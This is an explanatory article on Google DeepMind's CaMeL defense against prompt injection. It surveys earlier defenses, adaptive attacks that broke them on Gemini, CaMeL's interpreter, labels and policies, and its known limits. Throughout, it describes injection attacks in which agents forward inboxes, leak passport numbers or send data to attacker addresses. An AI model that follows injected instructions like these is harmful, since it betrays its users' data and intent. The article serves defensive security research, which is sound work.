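# CaMeL: Google DeepMind's 2025 system-level defense against prompt injection

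## Prompt injection and the attempts to train it away, to spring 2025

CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") is a design for protecting AI agents against prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads as data contains instructions that the agent then follows. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Most earlier work was on model-level defenses, which train or prompt the language model to ignore injected instructions. CaMeL is a system-level defense. Its designers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they put the protection in ordinary software around it. The record of earlier defenses largely justifies this pessimistic assumption.

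An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as functions that read a mailbox, send a message or change a calendar. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's unread emails. The agent calls the mail tool, which adds the text of every unread message to the model's input, alongside the user's request. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it calls the forwarding tool with the user's permissions, and the user may not notice. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from a third party rather than the user.

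Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates what the user wants from what a stranger wrote. Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called this mixing the "original sin" of language models.

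Willison, a software developer, had named the attack two and a half years earlier. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence containing an order, would obey the order. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this with SQL injection, an old flaw in web applications that build a database command by pasting a user's entry into a template. An attacker enters a quotation mark followed by a command to delete a table, and the database deletes it. The fix is to send the template and the entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. Willison hoped that model providers could offer the same thing, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

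Prompt injection and SQL injection both arise from mixing instructions with untrusted data, but the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over. A database engine can handle commands and data separately, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model just predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that developers may therefore never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. On that view, every model-level defense tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

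### Ranking, marking, warning and filtering

The most ambitious attempt was to teach the model the distinction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the application developer above the user and the user above anything that a tool returns. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. For web pages and other tool results, they assumed, more crudely, that any instruction is illegitimate. This assumption suits an agent that only summarizes mail, but it fits less well when a user asks the agent to do what a colleague's email requests.

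Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data, but the training also made the models refuse some harmless requests. The approach depends on learned behavior carrying over to inputs unlike the training examples, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

Marking the untrusted text takes less work, since it needs no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) tested three ways to do it: putting delimiters around the document, replacing every space in it with a special character, and encoding the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which looks unreadable but which a strong model can decode. In each case the prompt included an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiters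 cut the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) by about half on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Special characters cut it from about 50% to 3.1% in a summarization task, and encoding cut it to zero, though GPT-3.5 Turbo was poor at working with encoded text.

These are large effects, but the attacks were simple. Each of the 1,000 synthetic documents contained a demand to reply with a single keyword. Marking also relies on the model to act accordingly once it can tell where text came from, and no software outside the model enforces this.

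A plain warning in the prompt requires an even stronger assumption, that the model will follow the developer's sentence over the attacker's. One of Goodside's first examples in 2022 included such a warning, and GPT-3 still followed the injected instruction. Hines and colleagues measured almost no benefit from warnings alone on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Separate classifiers inspect the model's input or output. A developer who relies on one assumes that attacks look different from ordinary text and that the attacker cannot also fool the classifier. The second assumption looked doubtful from the start. Willison reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text also told the detector, itself a prompted language model, to report that no injection had taken place, and the detector did so.

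### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of the encouraging numbers came from tests with fixed attacks, which were written before the defense existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is developed against the specific defense being tested. The difference matters because a real attacker can keep trying. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, argued that if a protection against SQL injection worked in 99% of cases, someone would eventually find an exploit in the remainder. He also worried that each new version of a model may interpret the same prompt differently, so testing has to start again.

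That argument drew on experience with other software. In the same month as CaMeL, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) published measurements in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses from all of these families on 100 cases. Many of the defenses helped against fixed attacks. For example, fine-tuning on failed attacks cut the success rate on an agent built on the small open model Vicuna-7B from 56% to 12%. Adaptive attacks, however, succeeded more than half the time against every defense, including those on an agent built on Llama3-8B, where fixed attacks had worked only 9% of the time even with no defense. The attackers had full access to the models' internals, and both models were small, so the tests did not show whether a large commercial model would give way to attackers without that access.

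### The Gemini study

Google DeepMind answered the question for its own product, Gemini, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues), which appeared in May 2025, two months after CaMeL. Chongyang Shi, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and Andreas Terzis worked on both papers, so *Lessons* is not independent evidence on whether models need external defenses. Still, a company has little to gain from exaggerating how easily its own model leaks passport numbers.

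Each test began with a synthetic conversation that contained a private item, such as a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The simulated user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation in which the attacker had planted text. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini made a tool call that sent the private item to the attacker. Each attack text was tested on many conversations that had not been used to develop it, and the success rate is the share of those conversations in which it worked. Shi and colleagues used three automated attack methods, Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP, none of which needed access to the model's internals. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce.

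They then tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in the scenario with a calendar invitation and a passport number. In the fixed round they reused attack texts developed against the undefended model, and in the adaptive round they ran the attack methods again with the defense in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods in each round.

| Defense | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
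|---|---|---|
| Explanation and examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting (marking the untrusted text) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for statistically improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checking its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
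| Classifier that reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Across eight defenses and three methods, the adaptive attack matched or beat the fixed one in 16 of 24 comparisons. Some of the larger jumps are not visible in the best-of-three figures, such as Actor-Critic's rise from 18% to 82.4% against spotlighting. In two rows of the table, the adaptive figure is lower. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the automated search poor feedback without making the model any safer. Because an attacker can use whichever text works, the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

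Two defenses held up, the late warning and the classifier that never reads the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues think both probably overfit to the simple attack they tested, in which the attacker wanted just one extra tool call. The warning also told Gemini not to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to someone trustworthy. Still, the classifier may have held up because it judged a proposed action against the user's request alone, so the attacker could not address it directly. Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, on which CaMeL builds, relies on a similar separation.

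For Gemini 2.5, the team turned to adversarial training, fine-tuning the model on thousands of successful injections, each paired with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected one. They first tested the model on 1,799 prompts that contained attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools not covered in this training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team wrote that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped testing there.

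Shi and colleagues then ran the adaptive attacks in one email scenario and one calendar scenario. Averaged over both scenarios and all three methods, the success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, but the results varied widely. In the calendar scenario, Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while that of TAP, the strongest method, fell only from 100% to 94.6%. In the email scenario, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the protection may carry over poorly to unfamiliar tools. Shi and colleagues instead point to the greater capability of Gemini 2.5, which probably made natural-language attacks harder to suppress. Across successive versions of Gemini, they had occasionally seen models become easier to attack as instruction-following improved.

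Adding the warning to the trained model reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%. The same warning held it to 10.8% on the untrained Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that scenario came from the warning, the component the team trusted least outside this test.

These results are historical and describe the core Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, mostly in their Flash versions, without the further safeguards that Google puts around its products. The lesson about testing still applied in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 defenses against injections and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time.

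Models themselves have since improved a good deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Attacks succeeded at least occasionally against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover all the participants' attempts, so they are not comparable with the figures for a single optimized attack text. For Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test. However, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the common robustness evaluations as saturated, and according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive testing of defenses for web agents is still limited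 in scope.

In May 2025 Shi and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works but is not enough. They found that it need not make a model worse at its ordinary tasks, although earlier research had suggested it would. Their evidence on general ability is fairly coarse. The trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on the LMArena leaderboard, level with other top models at the time. Nobody can list every possible attack, so protection against unknown ones cannot be measured, and their own tests used the same three methods that had helped generate the training data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the public summary of the study, describes the goal as making attacks harder and costlier, and says that no model is completely immune. Shi and colleagues wrote that developers should never rely on the model's own judgment in isolation, and they named CaMeL as the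 kind of system-level defense that could complement adversarial training.

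## How CaMeL works: the design of March 2025

### The Dual LLM pattern and its flaw

One precaution against prompt injection is to keep untrusted text away from the model that can call tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and has access to tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumed that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results and calls the two models.

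Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1` and have it summarized. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. It uses the two variable names but never receives the text of the email or the summary, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, since a listed word cannot carry a new instruction.

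Willison called the result "pretty bad". Such an assistant would be harder to build and clumsier to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a further problem, which was new to Willison. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can change those steps. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different one. The agent then follows the planned steps and sends the document to the attacker.

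The pattern therefore protects the control flow (which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions) but not the data flow (which values pass from one action into the next). Dongol (2026) confirmed this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* with machine-checked proofs about a small formal model of agents. An injection into a dual-LLM agent cannot add a tool call. It can only corrupt an answer, but that may be enough for an attack to succeed. In one example, the quarantined model has access to the user's private notes while it drafts a reply to an email. The attacker's text makes the model quote the notes in the reply, and the agent sends the reply to the attacker, as planned.

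### From a request to a checked action

CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the controller with software that tracks where every value came from. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, including three of CaMeL's designers, describe CaMeL in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) as the most extreme form of the Dual LLM pattern, because the agent writes a complete program for each task.

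The privileged model writes this program before any tool runs. It uses a restricted version of Python, a language current models already write well. The restrictions exclude arbitrary `while` loops, for instance. Because the model cannot see a tool's result before deciding how to use it, the developer has to describe the form of each result in advance.

A custom interpreter then runs the program. It parses the code into a syntax tree and executes it node by node. Only the interpreter can call tools. It also carries out every assignment, so it can record which values each new value was computed from.

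To extract information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like any other function, with a question, the text and the type of answer required, such as an email address or a yes or no. An answer of the wrong type fails, so a paragraph of instructions cannot pass as an address. The type restricts only the form of the answer, however, so an attacker's email address would still pass.

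Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper and could run on the user's own device. Willison noted that this would help privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model would not see the emails and files that the tools return. It would still see the user's request, including anything private in it. A small model may be easier to fool, but the design already assumes that attackers can fool the quarantined model, so the main drawback would be more mistakes on text that contains no attack.

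Every value in the program carries capabilities, which in CaMeL are labels that describe the data. In older work on computer security, a capability is usually a token that gives its holder the right to do something. CaMeL's labels record a value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Different parts of one tool result can carry different labels. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a calendar event. Its readers depend on the user and the list of invitees, while its description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted otherwise.

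A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. Its permitted readers are usually only the people who may read all of the inputs, a rule set out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. An answer from the quarantined model likewise has to take its label from the whole input, because no one can tell which part shaped the answer.

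Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function the developer wrote for that tool. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The system can also refer a doubtful call to the user for approval. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) say the default is to refuse any call with an argument derived from untrusted data, but a tool's policy can be more permissive.

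These mechanisms all come from older branches of computer security. Control-flow integrity keeps an ordinary program's execution on paths fixed in advance, even when an attacker can corrupt the program's data. Access control decides whether to permit each requested action. Information-flow control, which dates to work by Dorothy Denning and others in the 1970s, labels data and restricts where labeled data may go. In its strictest form, noninterference, nothing that an attacker observes may depend on the user's secrets. Dongol points out that this is too strict for a useful agent. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. CaMeL's policies therefore have to distinguish legitimate flows of private data from illegitimate ones.

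As with the fix for SQL injection, untrusted text can supply a value but cannot become a command. Neither fix makes the value true.

### One request from start to finish

Take the request "Find Bob's email in my last email and send him a reminder", where the reminder concerns a meeting the next day. Willison gives a sketch of the program that CaMeL would produce. In a slightly simplified form it looks like this:

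```python
email = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "What is Bob's email address?", email, output_schema=EmailStr
)
send_email(
    recipient=address,
    subject="Our meeting tomorrow",
    body="Hi Bob, just a reminder that we are meeting tomorrow.",
)
```

The table shows the labels when the program reaches `send_email`. The last column applies if the mail tool marks each message as private to its sender and recipients.

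| Value | Source | Trusted? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | Mail tool, with text by an outside sender | No | The user and the sender |
| `address` | Quarantined model, from `email` | No | The user and the sender |
| Subject and body | Privileged model, from the user's request | Yes | Anyone |

In Willison's version of the policies, the agent may always call `get_last_email`, but it may call `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted.

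Suppose first that the email is honest and ends with Bob's real address. The quarantined model extracts the address correctly, but it is still labeled as untrusted, because the label records where a value came from and the interpreter can't check whether the sender was honest. The policy can therefore accept the address only on some other basis, such as a list of contacts the user has approved. If Bob is on the list, the system sends the reminder without asking the user. Otherwise, it shows the user the address and asks for approval, even though nothing is wrong.

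Suppose an attacker has planted a sentence in the email that gives a false address for Bob, and the quarantined model returns that address. The program and the labels are the same as before. The false address is not on the list, so the agent does not send the reminder unless the user approves. The attack still succeeds if the user clicks "yes" without reading the address. An attacker could also substitute the address of another approved contact, which would pass the check, and the reminder would go to the wrong colleague.

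Sending a reminder to the wrong colleague does little harm, but sending a confidential document might do a lot. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues mention a policy that forbids the agent to email private data to anyone who is not one of its permitted readers. In the meeting-notes example, such a policy would stop the document from going to the attacker's address, whatever the notes contained. It would also stop the document from going to Bob if he did not yet have access, which is quite likely given that he had to ask for it, and the user would then have to decide whether to send it.

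The attacker might instead try to change what the agent does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reworked the reminder example with an email whose postscript, in Bob's name, asked for a cancellation note instead of the reminder. A conventional agent running on GPT-4o sent the cancellation. A CaMeL-style agent running on GPT-5.2 sent the reminder, because the model had written the subject and body before the agent opened the email. The agents used different models, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the second result does not depend on GPT-5.2 being more resistant to injection.

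Unlike Willison's policy, the one Garby and colleagues used required the subject and body to be trusted but put no condition on the recipient, so it would have allowed an email to a false address. Willison's policy covers the recipient but not the text. If a program took the body of a message from an untrusted email, the attacker could write to the user's approved contacts in the user's name. Both policies are reasonable for the attacks they were meant to prevent.

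CaMeL's designers wrote a set of policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with and without injected instructions. One of the simpler policies, which Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce, covers changing the password of a bank account. It allows the change only if the new password comes from a trusted source, and otherwise denies it on the ground that the password did not come from the user. A password that the user types into the request passes this check. If an attacker puts a password into the description of a payment, and the quarantined model passes it on, the interpreter refuses the change.

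Nikolaou and colleagues also use the example of a request to look through the transactions and, if anything seems suspicious, change the password to one the user provides. The policy allows the change because the password comes from the user. But the quarantined model judges whether the transactions look suspicious, and an attacker may have written some of their descriptions. The attacker may well be able to control whether the password changes, though not what it changes to.

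### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues say an agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select among the program's existing branches but cannot add new ones. They call an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a given set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and the system enforces those policies on every tool call. If the set of policies is empty, the definition requires only control-flow integrity.

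Control-flow integrity holds even if an attacker dictates every answer the quarantined model gives. How much protection it provides depends on the program. If the user only wants a summary of the day's emails, the program contains no call that sends anything, so an injected instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, though the summary may still be false or misleading. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section and found that in 97, the attack needed tool calls or file reads that would normally never appear in the program for the user's task. In the other 47, the program could plausibly serve the attacker's purpose, so protection depends on the policies.

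One of the 97 easy cases was an exception. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies turned off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that went through the file line by line and had a branch for every available tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the actions. Control-flow integrity, as defined above, was intact because every branch was in the program, but the attacker had nearly as much freedom as with a conventional agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "branch steering" for an attack that pushes an agent into an existing but harmful branch.

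How well CaMeL protects the data flow depends on its policies, and strict policies also block legitimate work. Dongol added CaMeL-style labels and a rule against sending private values to an agent that drafts a reply with access to the user's private notes. The proof shows that the notes then stay secret however the quarantined model behaves. But the reply always inherits the notes' label, so the agent can never send it, even when it contains nothing private.

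When labels follow only the data, a program can also leak information through its choice of branch. In another of Dongol's examples, the program sends the attacker a 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and a 0 if it gives another. Both numbers are public, so the policy allows either message, but an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the private notes, and the attacker learns something about them. To close this channel, CaMeL has a STRICT mode in which a value also inherits the labels of the conditions that led to it. Dongol did not model this mode. In the password example, it would presumably label the new password as dependent on the transactions, and the policy would then block a change the user had asked for.

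Fixing the program in advance also limits what the agent can do. A user may ask it to do whatever is on today's to-do list, but the privileged model cannot plan those actions without reading the list. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner in Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, may look at untrusted content, but it then loses access to some actions, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains.

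### What users and developers must trust

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, first that the user's request is benign. The privileged model treats the request as instructions, so if an attacker persuades the user to paste in a malicious paragraph, CaMeL treats that paragraph as the user's own instructions. Willison had already pointed out this weakness in the Dual LLM pattern. The assumption also fails when one agent sends text from a document to a second agent as the user's request.

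Developers must also trust the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output of some tools. If a tool labels a stranger's text as the user's own, the policies will accept it. Developers also rely on the privileged model to interpret the user's request correctly. Injected text should not reach that model, but if it misinterprets the request and writes a bad program, only the policies can block the harmful actions.

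CaMeL's security depends on its interpreter. Garby and colleagues note that there is no proof that CaMeL's label tracking is sound, and that its designers called formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. The code that Garby and colleagues examined had gaps. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted.

A subtler leak comes from code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and then changes it to "not rich" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the marker as secret, although the marker reveals something about the balance. A later line can then send an email only if the marker is "rich", and the policy does not treat the email as depending on secret data. To exploit this, an attacker would need to get the privileged model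 to write such a program without being able to send it any text, so the leak is more a problem for CaMeL's claim to guarantee security than a practical threat.

Garby and colleagues also worry about how CaMeL handles errors. When a program fails, software outside the interpreter sends the error message to the privileged model to get a new one. The message may depend on untrusted data, and although CaMeL censors it, nobody has proved that this is enough. A gap in the censoring could open a path from untrusted text back to the privileged model, which is the kind of mistake Willison feared in 2023.

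## First results, known limits and Simon Willison's assessment, April to June 2025

### The benchmark and the scores

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that two of them, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, had helped build the year before. The benchmark has four suites, each with its own tools, invented data, user tasks and attacker goals (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024).

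| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
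| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same suite gives 629 attack cases, and a later version has 949. For each task, a short function checks the agent's answer and compares the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account before and after the run. A similar function checks whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark does not use a language model as a judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The main measures are the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate.

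Published accounts differ on the share of tasks CaMeL completes. Tallam and Miller report 67%, although they cite an unrelated paper for the figure. Two short summaries, Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) and Agent Communications Vault's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, give 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Aktagon also reports results for Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, so the 77% figure probably comes from a revision of the March paper.

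The drawback was much larger with an older model. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defenses for agents running on GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the figures its designers had published.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
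| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before reading any untrusted data, then disables the others. It is a much simpler form of isolation than CaMeL, yet it stops most of these attacks. When there is no attack, it completes about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL does. Under attack, CaMeL completes about as many tasks as the tool filter or an undefended system, given the margins of error.

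Some of CaMeL's lost task completion came from the models rather than the design. When a tool's output has no documented format, the privileged model cannot write code to parse it and has to leave the parsing to the quarantined model. According to Aktagon, newer models handle this better. Completion in the travel suite rose from 25% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 75% with Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to CaMeL.

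Aktagon also reports that CaMeL cut the number of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 300 to zero. Garby and colleagues explain why a couple of attacks on other configurations still counted as successes. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews that happened to contain the text AgentDojo's scoring function looks for. In the other, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers reasonably place this case outside their threat model because the agent did what the user asked, though the user still loses the money.

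### Why a perfect score is not a guarantee

CaMeL's designers counted a task as solved with provable security if the agent completed it while the interpreter enforced the fixed program and the policies. The 77% therefore measures usefulness under those restrictions. The other 23% of tasks were not necessarily unsafe. The model may have written a faulty program, or a policy may have blocked a step that the task needed.

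CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design and, if the interpreter works correctly, also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A benchmark can only show that particular attacks failed. AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed message telling the agent to do another task first. AgentDojo's designers warned that for any specific attack, it is easy to build a weak defense that stops it, and they hoped that others would add adaptive attacks.

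Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that a defense can stop every attack in AgentDojo and still fail against stronger ones. They built a filter called the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result to leave out suspected instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it matched CaMeL's 0% attack success rate and completed 74.1% of tasks when there was no attack. They then attacked it in three stages on the Slack suite. AgentDojo's own attack texts never succeeded. Templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy metadata worked in 12.5% of cases. A language model with information about the defense then revised its attacks over ten rounds and succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a filter that had let through less than 1% of attacks in its published AgentDojo results, failed in 75.5% of cases. They did not test CaMeL.

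Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, an account by one of Tramèr's funders, credits CaMeL with fending off "all known prompt injection attacks". AgentDojo cannot support such a broad claim, and it has flaws that affect the completion scores. In some cases the attacker's text overwrites information the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could succeed. In others, the scoring function marks an agent as failing because it sent a second message along with the right one. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent's completion rate under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

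### Limits known in 2025

CaMeL's designers wrote in the March paper that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved," citing mainly the work of writing and maintaining policies and the burden on users.

Even ordinary actions can need fairly intricate policies. Aktagon describes a rule that allows a calendar invitation if every participant may read the event's title, description and location, or if the user named all the participants. AgentDojo has 74 tools, and a large company may have hundreds. Tallam and Miller expect such a company to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody can audit as a whole. They recommend a dedicated policy language such as Rego, with shared modules for common rules like "share only within the company". This should make mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data.

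When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, CaMeL asks the user, and users who are asked often start to approve requests without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking an outgoing email is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user can miss private data that an attacker has made the agent encode in invisible characters.

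Tallam and Miller suggest reserving approvals for riskier actions. The agent could list calendar events after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file on the basis of untrusted data, and require stronger authentication to send money. They did not test this on CaMeL. Labels can also reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* tested agents other than CaMeL that used similar labels to track information flow. They needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than an agent without such tracking, for the same share of completed tasks.

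CaMeL also does little about false or misleading text that goes only to the user. Suppose a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The quarantined model may follow it and give the user bad advice without making any forbidden tool call for the interpreter to block. Tallam and Miller describe a more dangerous version, in which a PDF contains an instruction, formatted like a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. The agent repeats the instruction in its summary, and the reader follows it. They propose scanning the agent's answers for such text, which would bring back the kind of fallible detector CaMeL was meant to avoid relying on.

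Some tasks do not fit a program written in advance. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the sequence of tool calls depends on data that the agent reads along the way. It does in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks, or about a fifth of all 97. CaMeL can still handle some of these, because a program can contain a branch. For example, the program can create a calendar event if the quarantined model finds a meeting request in the user's email. Writing a branch for every useful next step in an open-ended investigation is much harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions from a company's databases. Normally, the agent reads the result of one query and writes another if something is missing. It can't do this if the model that writes the queries is not allowed to see the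 results.

Information can also leak without any forbidden value passing into a tool call. If a program contacts a supplier's website once for each unpaid invoice, the supplier can count the visits. A program's running time, or whether it stops with an error, may also depend on private data and so reveal something about it. CaMeL's STRICT mode addresses the counting problem, but Aktagon describes leaks through errors as reduced rather than eliminated. Tallam and Miller propose the usual remedies for timing leaks, such as padding sensitive operations so they always take the same time, which would slow the agent.

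Garby and colleagues point out that when a policy blocks a program, the block itself may reveal one fact about a secret, such as whether an account balance exceeds a threshold. One such leak may not matter much, but CaMeL does not track what each failure reveals, so retries with different thresholds could extract the whole balance. Like the leak through skipped code, this would be hard for an outside attacker to exploit.

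Finally, CaMeL is slower and more expensive than an ordinary agent. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Tasks used 13,463 input tokens on average, but the median was only 3,643, so a minority of tasks accounted for much of the input. CaMeL took 8,417 seconds to complete the attacked runs of the banking and Slack suites, about two and a half times as long as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own filters.

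Tallam and Miller propose saving time by reusing programs for common requests and combining many documents into a single query to the quarantined model. They do not discuss the security risk of combining documents. If the quarantined model reads 100 receipts together, an instruction in one of them can change the amounts the model extracts from the other 99.

### Willison's case against more AI

On 11 April 2025, Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible mitigation he had seen that "doesn't just throw more AI at the problem". He said he liked it partly because it built on his own Dual LLM pattern. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that CaMeL seemed like "an important advance".

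Willison based his judgment on his 2022 argument that attackers will find the 1% of cases that a 99% effective defense misses. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and attackers who learn from their failures should do better. Adding a second model to check the first does not solve the problem, because the attacker can search for a text that fools both.

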